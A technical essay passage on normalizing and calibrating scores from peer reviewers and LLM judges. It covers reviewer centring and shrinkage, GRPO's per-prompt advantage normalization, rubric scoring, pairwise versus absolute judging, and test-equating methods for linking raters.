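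Subtracting a reviewer's mean score from each of their scores is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each paper with the others that reviewer scored. This removes the reviewer's general tendency to score high or low, but it makes a paper's score depend on which other papers the reviewer happened to be assigned.

Cortes and Lawrence's estimates for NeurIPS 2014 show that centring can add much more variance than it removes. Reviewer offsets had a variance of 0.24, while shared quality and individual opinion together had a variance of 2.55. The average of a reviewer's $n-1$ other papers therefore has a variance of $2.55/(n-1)$, or about 1.28 for a reviewer with three papers. That is more than five times the 0.24 of unwanted variance that centring removes.

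If papers go to reviewers at random and each paper gets three reviews, the share of variance in the average score that reflects shared quality is:

| Papers per reviewer | Raw scores | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Centring improves scores only when each reviewer rates more than about 12 papers, and even a perfect correction would reach only 0.75. Where raters differ more in severity, as in the creativity ratings described earlier, centring would help with far fewer items per rater.

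The standard deviation is harder still to estimate. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of three of them falls between 0.16 and 1.92 times the true value in 95% of cases. With only three scores, a z-score also can't exceed about 1.15. If one reviewer gives 6, 6 and 7 and another gives 2, 2 and 10, the 7 and the 10 both get that maximum. If a third reviewer gives 3, 5 and 9, the 9 gets only 1.09 and ranks below the first reviewer's 7.

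John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, reported trying this kind of correction: "We experimented with reviewer normalization and generally found it significantly harmful." The remark doesn't specify the method and describes only one conference, but the result is what one would expect from the calculation above.

### Shrinking the correction

A better estimate of a reviewer's offset takes into account how little a few scores can show. Shrinkage moves the reviewer's average toward the average of the whole group before using it:

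$$\hat b_r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma^2/n}\,(\bar S_r - \mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of reviewers' offsets, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one reviewer's scores around their own level. The fraction rises from near 0 toward 1 as the reviewer scores more items.

Suppose a reviewer's three papers average 4 at a conference where the average is 6. Centring treats the reviewer as 2 points too strict and adds 2 points to each score. Shrinkage adds only a fraction of that. With the NeurIPS variances, the fraction is $0.24/(0.24 + 2.55/3) = 0.22$, so each score rises by 0.44 points. For a reviewer with the same average over 12 papers, the fraction is 0.53 and the correction is 1.06 points. With 100 papers, the fraction is 0.90 and the correction is 1.8 points.

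For reviewers who each score three papers, a single raw score accounts for 46% of the variance in shared quality. Full centring lowers this to 33%, while shrinkage raises it only to 47%.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer's papers were a random sample. If an editor sends the weakest submissions to one experienced reviewer, that reviewer's low average reflects the papers, and even a small upward correction makes the scores less accurate. If other reviewers of the same papers also gave low scores, the papers were probably weak.

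A conference could also use a reviewer's record from other conferences, and *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* includes simulations in which such information helps. The paper is mainly about a side effect, which is that adjusting for reviewers' strictness can reveal who wrote a review. Suppose a conference publishes its reviews without names, and a paper with a lukewarm review gets in. If people know that reviewer X is strict and reviewer Y isn't, they can guess that X wrote the review and that the conference adjusted for X's strictness. The paper proposes adding some randomness to the decisions, which protects reviewers' identities but means that the conference sometimes accepts the worse paper.

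### Fitting papers and reviewers together

Other methods estimate the quality of every paper and the scale of every reviewer at once, using the papers that reviewers have in common. Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021), in *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, assume that a reviewer perceives a paper's quality with some error and then converts that perception into a score:

$$y = f_r(x + \epsilon).$$

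Their method fits the qualities $x$ and the conversions $f_r$ by minimizing the sum of squared errors $\epsilon^2$ over all the scores. The user decides what shapes $f_r$ may take, such as a straight line or any curve that rises with quality.

In the main simulation, a conference accepted 100 of 1,000 papers, and 1,000 reviewers with linear scales scored five papers each. The table shows what percentage of the 100 best papers each method picked.

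| Method | No perception error | With perception error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40.0 | 39.2 |
| Quadratic program (earlier method) | 97.1 | 69.2 |
| Bayesian model (earlier method) | 76.2 | 71.5 |
| Least squares, any rising curve | 91.7 | 75.9 |
| Least squares, straight lines | 100 | 80.1 |

These gains are large, but the simulated conference was well suited to them. The reviewers' scales were in fact linear, and they differed enough that plain averages missed 60% of the best papers even when nobody misjudged anything. The perception error was also small, with a standard deviation of 0.5 compared with 1.2 for quality. In the NeurIPS estimates, by contrast, individual opinion varied as much as shared quality.

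Tan and colleagues also tried real data, in which students at the University of Hamburg graded one another's homework and teaching assistants' grades served as the true quality. The task was to pick the better half of the submissions. The plain average got 80.9% right. Least squares with straight lines got 82.2% right and reduced the gap in true quality between the best possible selection and the actual one from 0.48 to 0.38. The other three methods did slightly worse than the plain average, at 78.5% to 80.3%. Least squares with straight lines may therefore be worth using when reviewers share enough papers, but the simulation is a poor guide to how much it will help.

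### When the scale can have any shape

All of these corrections assume something about the form of a rater's scale. In the problem described earlier, where two reviewers are randomly assigned one of two items each, Wang and Shah assume only that each reviewer would score the better item higher. Centring is useless here because each reviewer gives only one score, and subtracting the reviewer's average from it always leaves 0.

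They first prove that no deterministic rule, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same scores, can beat a coin toss in every case. There are only two possible assignments, each with probability one half, so in any given case such a rule is right 0%, 50% or 100% of the time. To beat 50% in every case, it would have to be right every time. But the reviewers' scales could be anything, so any pair of scores is compatible with either item being better, and any answer the rule gives is wrong in some case.

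If one reviewer always scores above 0.6 and another always scores below 0.4, picking the item with the higher score always selects the lenient reviewer's item, which is the better one half the time.

The randomized rule mentioned earlier does beat a coin toss in every case. If the two scores are $y_1$ and $y_2$, it picks the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1 + w(|y_1 - y_2|)}{2},$$

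where $w$ is any function that rises with the gap and stays between 0 and 1, such as $w(x) = x/(1+x)$. To see why this works, subtract the worse item's score from the better item's under each of the two assignments. The two differences add up to

$$[f_1(x_1) - f_1(x_2)] + [f_2(x_1) - f_2(x_2)],$$

where $x_1$ is the quality of the better item and $x_2$ that of the worse one. Both brackets are positive, because each reviewer would give the better item a higher score. If one assignment misleads, its gap must therefore be smaller than the gap in the other assignment. The rule leans less on the misleading gap than on the correct one, and on average it comes out ahead.

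Wang and Shah relate this to a puzzle in which someone sees one of two unknown numbers and has to guess whether it is the larger. Thomas Cover's 1987 solution is to draw a random threshold and guess "larger" if the visible number exceeds it. The threshold sometimes falls between the two numbers, and then the guess is certain to be right. Otherwise it is right half the time.

The theorem shows that raw scores from unlinked raters contain some information, but the rule only outputs a guess about which item is better. It doesn't put the scores on a common scale. Its advantage over chance can be much smaller than in the earlier example. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the two items 0.99 and 0.98 and the strict one would give them 0.02 and 0.01. With the function above, the rule is right 50.1% of the time. If the assignment isn't random, and the lenient rater always scores system A while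 the strict one always scores system B, A gets the higher score whether or not it is better, so the rule favors A every time.

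## Normalizing scores within each prompt

Responses to one prompt all answer the same request, whereas one reviewer's batch of papers may be better than another's. Comparing a response only with others to the same prompt therefore avoids having to judge how hard different prompts are, but it discards information about whether the responses were all good or all bad.

Evaluators can subtract the prompt's average score, also divide by the prompt's standard deviation, or ask a rater which of two responses is better. Suppose a judge scores three responses to each of three prompts:

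| Prompt | Judge's scores | Minus the prompt's mean | Also divided by the standard deviation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 8, 7 | +1, 0, −1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |
| 2 | 3, 2, 1 | +1, 0, −1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |
| 3 | 8.1, 8.0, 7.9 | +0.1, 0, −0.1 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |

Subtracting the mean makes prompts 1 and 2 look identical, although the worst answer to prompt 1 scored 7 and the best answer to prompt 2 scored 3. Dividing by the standard deviation makes prompt 3 look the same too, so a gap of 0.1 counts as much as a gap of 1. Ranking the answers discards both the level of the scores and the size of the gaps. Direct pairwise comparisons can still reveal differences that separate ratings miss, because the rater sees both answers side by side.

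Normalizing scores within each prompt discards information that matters for filtering a dataset, but not for picking the best answer to each prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that when they filtered a dataset, subtracting each prompt's average reward lowered the human ratings of the responses they kept.

### Group-relative training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used algorithm of this kind. For each prompt, it works as follows:

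1. The model in training writes a group of $G$ responses, often 8 or 16.
2. A reward source scores each one. It may be a program that checks the answer, a reward model or an LLM judge.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score $\mu$ from each score $R_i$.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$.

The final number, a z-score within the group, is called the advantage:

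$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training then makes the text of responses with positive advantages more likely and that of responses with negative advantages less likely, roughly in proportion to the size of the advantage. (The full algorithm also limits how far the model can change in one step.)

Suppose a judge gives four responses a 7, a 5, a 5 and a 3. The average is 5, so the differences from the average are +2, 0, 0 and −2. Their squares average 2, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt 2$, or about 1.41. The table also shows two other judges who see the same quality differences.

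| Judge | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 5, 5, 3 | 5 | 1.41 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 2 points more lenient | 9, 7, 7, 5 | 7 | 1.41 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Half the spread | 3.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.71 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

Adding a constant $c$ to every score also adds it to the average, so $(R_i + c) - (\mu + c) = R_i - \mu$. A judge can therefore be much stricter on one prompt than on another without affecting training. This works only when the constant is the same for every response and no shifted score would fall outside the scale. If the judge were 5 points more lenient on a scale that stops at 10, the four scores would be 10, 10, 10 and 8, and the best response would get the same advantage as the two middling ones.

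Subtracting a prompt's average score does less harm in training than in data filtering, because the model has to learn which answer to give to a prompt, which doesn't require comparing the quality of a poem with that of a program. Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the expected direction of training unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy.

The lost level matters when all the responses in a group get the same score. Every difference is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt, whether all its responses succeeded or all failed. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this formula to 215,608 mathematics problems that a small Llama model had attempted 64 times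 each. They found that 44% of groups would be unanimous with eight responses per group, and 17% with 64.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups whose responses all get the same score and samples replacements. Another option is to compare each response with a fixed constant, so that a group of eight failures still produces an update. The constant has a clear meaning when a program checks the answers, but with an LLM judge it would bring the judge's severity back into the training signal.

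### How the division weights prompts

Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much each prompt contributes to training. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is $p$, so a correct answer is $1-p$ above it and a wrong answer is $p$ below it. The variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

In a large group, the standard deviation is therefore close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing by it multiplies the prompt's update by

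$$w(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

For a prompt that the model solves half the time, the weight is 2. For one it solves 5% or 95% of the time, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.0475} = 0.218$ and the weight is 4.6.

Even with these weights, the medium prompt has more influence than the hard one. Without the division, prompts at the extremes contribute very little, because nearly all their responses get the same reward. In the simplest model, where one parameter controls the chance $p$ of solving a prompt, the average update is $p(1-p)$ without the division and $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it. Without the division, the prompt solved half the time therefore has 5.3 times the effect of the one solved 5% of the time, and the division reduces this ratio to 2.3.

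The formula also assumes a large group. With eight responses, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, from a 7–1 split, so the weight never exceeds 3.0. The prompt solved 5% of the time gets no correct answer in about two-thirds of its groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that in large groups, prompts solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would supply 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised their share only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

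The simulation used 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own parameter, and no language model. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits it. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards is never above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. Some of the difference may come from these larger updates.

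### Whether to divide

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, argue against the division when rewards are dense, meaning that they can take many values, and also noisy. They write each reward as true quality plus noise. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise, the standard deviation of a group's rewards is about

$$\sqrt{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \tau^2}.$$

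Suppose the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of 0.1. When the responses to a prompt differ in quality by a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for 1% of the variance in their rewards. When quality varies by only 0.05, noise accounts for 80%. Dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation gives both groups the same variance, so a group that is mostly noise affects training as much as one with real differences in quality. Subtracting only the mean keeps the noisy group's effect small.

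To test this, Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses per prompt scored by a reward model. They then compared the trained models' answers with a baseline's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, using GPT-4o as the judge and adjusting for length. The win rate was 48.7% with the division and 52.6% without it. In two other versions of the training, which also rewarded diverse responses, leaving out the division raised the win rate by 5.3 and 3.5 points. All three comparisons agree, but each rests on single training runs, so chance could account for part of the gain. On mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

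*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues for dividing by the standard deviation. It proves, for a simplified model, that a prompt's expected reward has less curvature as a function of the model's parameters when $p(1-p)$ is small. An algorithm can take larger steps where there is less curvature, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the steps larger for those prompts. Dividing should therefore speed up learning when the prompts in a batch differ in how often the model solves them.

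Their experiments compare three treatments that all subtract the prompt's mean. One then divides by the prompt's own standard deviation, one divides by a standard deviation shared by the whole batch, and one doesn't divide. The batch-wide version is a useful control because it changes the overall size of the updates but not the relative weight of the prompts. The table gives final accuracy for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

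| Treatment | Easier school problems | Harder school problems | Competition problems, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's own standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Batch-wide standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| No division | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

Dividing by the prompt's own standard deviation did best in all three columns, though with three runs, its lead over dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation on the harder school problems could be chance. All treatments used the learning rate that suited training without division, so the comparison didn't favor dividing.

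The advantage disappeared for a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, that could already solve 68% of its training problems. Accuracy was 85.9% with the prompt's own standard deviation, 85.4% with the batch-wide one and 86.1% without division, all within the variation between runs. Division could make little difference because few prompts still produced mixed results, those that did were similar in difficulty, and the weights in groups of eight range only from 2 to 3. Choosing prompts by how much their rewards varied, which mostly avoided the ones the model had already mastered, did slightly better at 87.1%. On a harder training set, the prompt's own standard deviation did best again, but with only one run per treatment.

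These results are compatible because a small standard deviation means different things for different rewards. When a program reliably checks answers, a group with one success and seven failures contains a real difference between right and wrong answers. But if a reward model gives eight answers nearly the same score, they may be equally good. The weight also can't exceed 3 for right-or-wrong rewards in groups of eight, while for continuous rewards it can grow without limit as the scores move closer together.

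An LLM judge's scores are more like a reward model's. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same responses 50 times each on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6. If eight equally good responses each got one such score, dividing by the standard deviation of the eight scores would turn this noise into advantages as large as those in a group with real differences in quality.

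For such rewards, I expect dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation to be safer. If the whole batch has a standard deviation of 2, noise of 0.6 shrinks to 0.3 instead of growing to 1. This still corrects for a judge who generally uses a wide or narrow part of the scale, but not for a spread that varies from prompt to prompt. However, Ge and colleagues tried it only with right-or-wrong rewards, so this remains to be tested.

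### Why the judge still matters

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found large differences between models trained with different judges, even though GRPO removes each judge's severity and spread. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on medical and science prompts, each with its own rubric of weighted criteria. A judge read the rubric and gave each response one overall rating, and GRPO normalized the ratings in groups of eight. The researchers tried five judges with the same rubrics.

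On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which judge was used in training. The untrained model scored 0.257, so the gap between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%, averaged over five training runs per judge. One of the training judges, GPT-4o mini, also graded the HealthBench answers, which could favor the model it had trained. GPQA Diamond has an answer key, so that overlap can't explain the differences there.

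A general offset can't explain them either, unless it pushes many ratings to the end of the scale. Judges can still differ in how they order the responses to a prompt and how far apart they score them. A preference for long answers, for example, raises the scores of some responses in a group more than others. After training with the open model gpt-oss-120b as judge, 97% of responses reached a cap of 4,000 characters, compared with 16% after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 4% before training. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o mini reduced the share at the cap from 43% to 0.2%, and the HealthBench score rose slightly.

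Averaging two judges' ratings didn't solve the problem. A model trained with Gemini as the judge scored 0.296, one trained with DeepSeek scored 0.338, and one trained on their average rating scored 0.307. This is probably partly because GRPO normalizes only the combined rating, so the judge whose ratings vary more has more influence. The score rose to 0.347 when Liu and colleagues gave an advantage of zero to the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most. They tried several disagreement thresholds and reported the best result, so the gain may be smaller on new data.

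### Dividing by a prompt's rubric points

A rubric also allows normalization that doesn't depend on the other responses. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 legal and financial tasks, works this way. Professionals wrote between 10 and 30 criteria for each task and weighted them from −10 to +10, with positive weights for things a good answer should contain and negative weights for faults. An LLM judge decides whether the response meets each criterion.

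The scoring follows HealthBench. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the response's score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j > 0} w_j}.$$

A task's score is the points earned, including penalties, divided by the most points a response could earn. The benchmark averages these scores over tasks and clips the average to between 0 and 1. For example, if a rubric has weights of +10, +6, +4 and −5, a response that meets the first two criteria and commits the penalized fault earns 11 of 20 points, or 55%.

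Akyürek and colleagues use another version to compare categories of criteria, because some categories contain only penalties and the most points a response could earn there is zero. It measures the distance from the lowest possible total $L$ to the highest possible total $U$:

$$s' = \frac{\sum_j w_j m_j - L}{U - L}.$$

The same response now gets $(11 + 5)/(20 + 5)$, or 64%. A response that meets none of the criteria gets 0% by the first formula and 20% by the second, and the second figure depends on the rubric. Percentages from the two formulas are therefore not interchangeable.

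With both formulas, when all the responses to a prompt are poor, they all get low percentages, because the expert fixed the denominator in advance. Group-relative scores lose this information. Both formulas also remove arbitrary differences in the number of points, so doubling all the weights doesn't change the percentages.

But the percentage still depends on what the expert chose to ask for. For example, if one rubric has two essential points worth 10 each, and another has the same two plus ten optional details worth 2 each, an answer that scores 50% on the first has missed an essential point, while an answer that scores 50% on the second may have covered both and none of the details. PRBench reduces this problem by defining what the weights mean. For instance, it gives a weight of 8 to 10 to points without which an answer would be inadequate. But it doesn't limit how many optional criteria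 an expert adds.

Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria they reviewed in PRBench. This is good evidence that individual criteria are valid, but one rubric made of valid criteria can still be more demanding than another. The best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, which doesn't establish that they are equally good at both. The benchmark's "Hard" subset consists of the tasks with the lowest average scores, so some may be there because their rubrics are strict rather than because the tasks are difficult.

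### Pointwise or pairwise judging

Asking for a direct comparison avoids absolute scores. In Landesberg's experiment, it captured nearly three times as much of the possible gain as picking the answer with the higher absolute score. Other studies that seem conclusive are harder to interpret.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that LLM judges are better at ordering responses than at measuring them. He reanalyzed 480 responses from a public dataset in which GPT-4.1 nano was the judge and GPT-5 supplied the reference labels. The judge's scores correlated with the labels at only 0.39. When Sood paired up the responses, the one with the higher judge score also had the higher label in 73.6% of pairs.

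That figure is not evidence for pairwise judging, because the judge never compared two responses. The signs come from subtracting the same absolute scores, mostly across different prompts. The 73.6% also leaves out ties, which were common because 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85. When ties count as half right, agreement falls to 64.1%. For two sets of bell-shaped scores with correlation $r$, the expected agreement is

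$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 62.8% for a correlation of 0.39. These scores aren't bell-shaped, but the closeness of the two figures suggests that the correlation and the sign agreement mostly describe the same moderate accuracy in different units.

Sood also has 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The judge gave both responses the same score in 23 pairs and picked the right winner in 22 of the other 26 (84.6%). But 18 of the 26 included a response from a system set up to be unhelpful, and the judge got all 18 right. It got 4 of the remaining 8 right, but 8 pairs are too few to show how well the scores separate answers of similar quality.

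In Yagubyan's study, the two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, each directly compared one pair of responses 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that task. Most tasks were far more stable, with medians of 4% and 6% for the two judges, but on 8 of the 29 tasks each judge's rate was above 20%.

This is not as bad as the title *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests. Yagubyan deliberately chose responses of similar quality, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the judges often had little reason to prefer one. The judges also ran at a temperature of 1, and the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9% at a temperature of 0. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the two responses in each trial, so a judge that favors whichever answer comes first would appear inconsistent.

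Response order alone can have a large effect on a judge's verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip? (2026)* tested four small open models on 100 pairs. Repeating a comparison in the same order changed none of the verdicts, while swapping the two responses changed between 19 and 47 of them. Repeated runs in a single order would therefore not have revealed the effect.

Yagubyan is also concerned that judges pick winners even when their own absolute scores barely differ. The average gap between the two responses' scores was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Forced choices may exaggerate trivial differences, or side-by-side comparison may reveal differences that the scores miss. The study has no reference labels with which to test these explanations.

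The absolute scores were at least as unstable, though. If each score has random error with a standard deviation of 0.6, the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85. Ignoring rounding, a true gap of 0.36 would then come out with the wrong sign about a third of the time. So the 13.6% isn't a reason to go back to single absolute scores.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) measured both kinds of judging with newer models, on a larger scale and at a temperature of 0. Four judges evaluated ten systems, and each judge repeated every evaluation ten times. On Arena-Hard, judges compare an answer with a fixed baseline answer, while on MT-Bench they give an absolute score from 1 to 10. The table shows how often two runs produced different winners. On MT-Bench, the winner is the system with the higher score on a question.

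| Judge | Disagreement on Arena-Hard (pairwise) | Disagreement on MT-Bench (absolute) | Average MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.4% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.2% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 14.7% | 7.64 |

All four judges were more consistent in the pairwise test, but the benchmarks use different prompts, and Arena-Hard's baseline is an old model that may be easy to tell apart from newer ones. The disagreements mostly averaged out over hundreds of prompts. On the pairwise benchmarks, no system switched between beating and losing to the baseline when a judge repeated the evaluation.

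Changing the judge made a bigger difference, shifting average MT-Bench scores for the same answers by almost 2 points. Pairwise judging avoids this offset, but the judges still disagreed on the ranking. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put about 13 of the 45 pairs of systems in opposite orders. A length limit had cut off some of the answers, and the judges may have treated those differently. Reports of win rates, like reports of average scores, therefore need to name the judge.

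## Scaling the whole dataset and linking scores through shared items

Many pipelines put every score in a dataset through one formula, whoever gave it and whatever the prompt. The usual choices are a z-score, min-max scaling and a percentile:

$$z = \frac{S - \bar S}{s}, \qquad m = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}, \qquad p = \text{share of the other scores below } S.$$

The average $\bar S$, the standard deviation $s$ and the extremes come from the whole dataset. In the earlier example, a lenient rater scored two answers to prompt E 9 and 7, and a strict rater scored two answers to prompt H 4 and 2.

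| Answer | Raw score | Z-score | Min-max | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer to E | 9 | +1.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second answer to E | 7 | +0.56 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First answer to H | 4 | −0.56 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Second answer to H | 2 | −1.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three formulas change the units of rater and prompt effects but don't remove them. Each formula rises with the raw score, so the order stays 9, 7, 4, 2. The answers to E still rank above the answers to H, even though the same four scores could have come from better answers to H. If the lenient rater adds 2 points to every score they give, that bonus remains in the z-scores as $2/s$.

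Changing the units of scores can be useful, for example in reinforcement learning, where larger rewards produce larger updates. Rewards from 0 to 1,000 therefore need a much smaller learning rate than rewards from 0 to 1. Dividing all rewards by the same standard deviation lets developers keep their settings when the scale changes. It also avoids the unequal weighting of prompts that comes with group-relative rewards.

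Each rescaled score depends on the other scores in the dataset. Suppose a software error records the 9 as 90. Min-max scaling then turns the 7 into 0.06 and the 4 into 0.02, and the z-scores of the three correct entries all fall between −0.50 and −0.64. Percentiles don't change here, because the 9 was already the highest score. But adding a hundred poor responses would raise the percentile of every decent one.

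Scaling each month's scores separately can hide a trend. *Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (2025), a teaching text on educational testing, gives the example of a 40-question test whose average rises from 27 to 30 between two years with different questions. The test may have become easier, or the students may have improved. Scaling both years to the same average would remove the 3-point rise in either case. To keep real changes visible, evaluators can calculate the average and standard deviation once, on a fixed reference set, and use them to scale all later scores.

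### Converting one rater's scores to another's scale

Linking uses items that both raters have scored to place their scores on one scale. Testing organizations link different editions of a test in the same way, using shared questions. According to Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, one of the methods below dates to 1922, and shared questions were first used to link editions of the SAT, an American college admissions test, in 1941. Equating is the strictest form of linking, and it allows a converted score to replace an original one for any purpose.

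Let $\mu_X$ and $\sigma_X$ be the average and standard deviation of the strict rater's scores on the shared items, and $\mu_Y$ and $\sigma_Y$ those of the lenient rater. A mean offset converts the strict rater's score $x$ to the lenient rater's scale by adding the average gap:

$$y = x + (\mu_Y - \mu_X).$$

Linear equating also corrects for spread:

$$y = \mu_Y + \frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}\,(x - \mu_X).$$

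Equipercentile equating matches scores that have the same rank:

$$y = G^{-1}\big(F(x)\big),$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of shared items that the strict rater scores at $x$ or below, and $G$ is the same function for the lenient rater. If 30% of the items get a 4 or less from the strict rater and 30% get a 6 or less from the lenient one, a 4 becomes a 6. This method can correct a rater who is strict in only one part of the scale.

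In the four-score example, suppose both raters also score one shared response, and the lenient rater gives it a 6 and the strict rater a 4. The offset is 2, so the strict rater's scores for the answers to H rise from 4 and 2 to 6 and 4, still below the 9 and 7 for the answers to E. An offset of 5 would raise them to 9 and 7, a tie. An offset of 8 would raise them to 12 and 10, above the answers to E, though 12 is outside the ten-point scale. As before, this assumes that neither prompt has an offset of its own.

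With a second shared item, we can also estimate spread. If the lenient rater gives the two items 8 and 4 and the strict rater gives them 5 and 3, the averages are 6 and 4, and the offset is again 2. But the lenient rater's scores are twice as far apart, so the linear formula for converting a strict score $x$ to the lenient rater's scale is $y = 6 + 2(x - 4)$. The strict rater's 4 still becomes a 6, but a 2 stays a 2, whereas adding the offset alone would make it a 4.

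Equipercentile equating is the most flexible of these methods and needs the most data. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 methods on 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two overlapping versions, took different students' scores for each, and checked every method's conversion against a reference conversion calculated from the full data of at least 5,000 students. (Exam versions correspond to raters here, and students to responses.) Other methods consistently beat unsmoothed equipercentile equating, even though it had produced the reference conversion. With 100 or fewer students per version, the best methods were Rasch models and a simple formula that matches the averages while keeping 0 at 0 and the maximum at the maximum. A formula like that would also avoid the impossible 12. Many of the methods performed similarly, so the choice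 among the better ones rarely matters much.

### How many shared items, and which ones

To test how many human-scored essays it takes to correct an LLM judge's offset, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offset from random sets of 10, 30 or 100 of the Portuguese essays, then applied the correction to 400 other essays. Averaged over the 12 judges, the typical error against the human score was 191 points out of 1,000 without correction. It fell to 167 with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

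Ten essays look almost as good as a hundred here only because most of the error comes from disagreement about individual essays. With differences of about 160 points on individual essays, an offset estimated from $n$ essays has a standard error of $160/\sqrt{n}$, or about 51 points for 10 essays and 16 for 100. Averaging many scores reduces the disagreement about individual essays but not the error in the offset, which pushes every score in the same direction. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) similarly warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that one faulty conversion of test scores can affect every examinee. Estimating a judge's offset from the human scores to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, would take nearly 1,000 essays. Two versions of one judge agree more closely, so measuring the shift between them that precisely would take 85 to 415 essays.

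The shared items also need to cover the range of quality. If they all score 7 or 8, they give no direct evidence of how the raters score poor items, and a little noise can badly distort the estimated spread. For a given number of items, doubling the spread of their quality roughly halves the standard error of the multiplier.

Two scales aligned on one shared item can still disagree on others. Sachdeva and Boudol compared a scale built from LLM ratings of hateful comments with one built from human ratings, shifting the human scale until the two agreed on the question about sentiment. The questions about respect, attack and insult then had similar spacing on both scales. The questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide did not, because the LLMs flagged these less readily. If the scales had been aligned on genocide instead, the milder questions would have been out of line.

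Choosing the shared items carefully helps most when there are few of them. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges score recorded conversations between strangers, which the participants had rated in surveys. They measured how far the judges' scores would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the human scores. Without calibration, the distance was about 0.7. Matching the average and standard deviation on eight random conversations reduced it to 0.64, while using eight conversations that had worked well for other judges reduced it to 0.49. With 128 conversations, random and selected sets did equally well. Matching only the lowest and highest scores made the distance larger than it was without calibration, because each of those scores depends on a single conversation.

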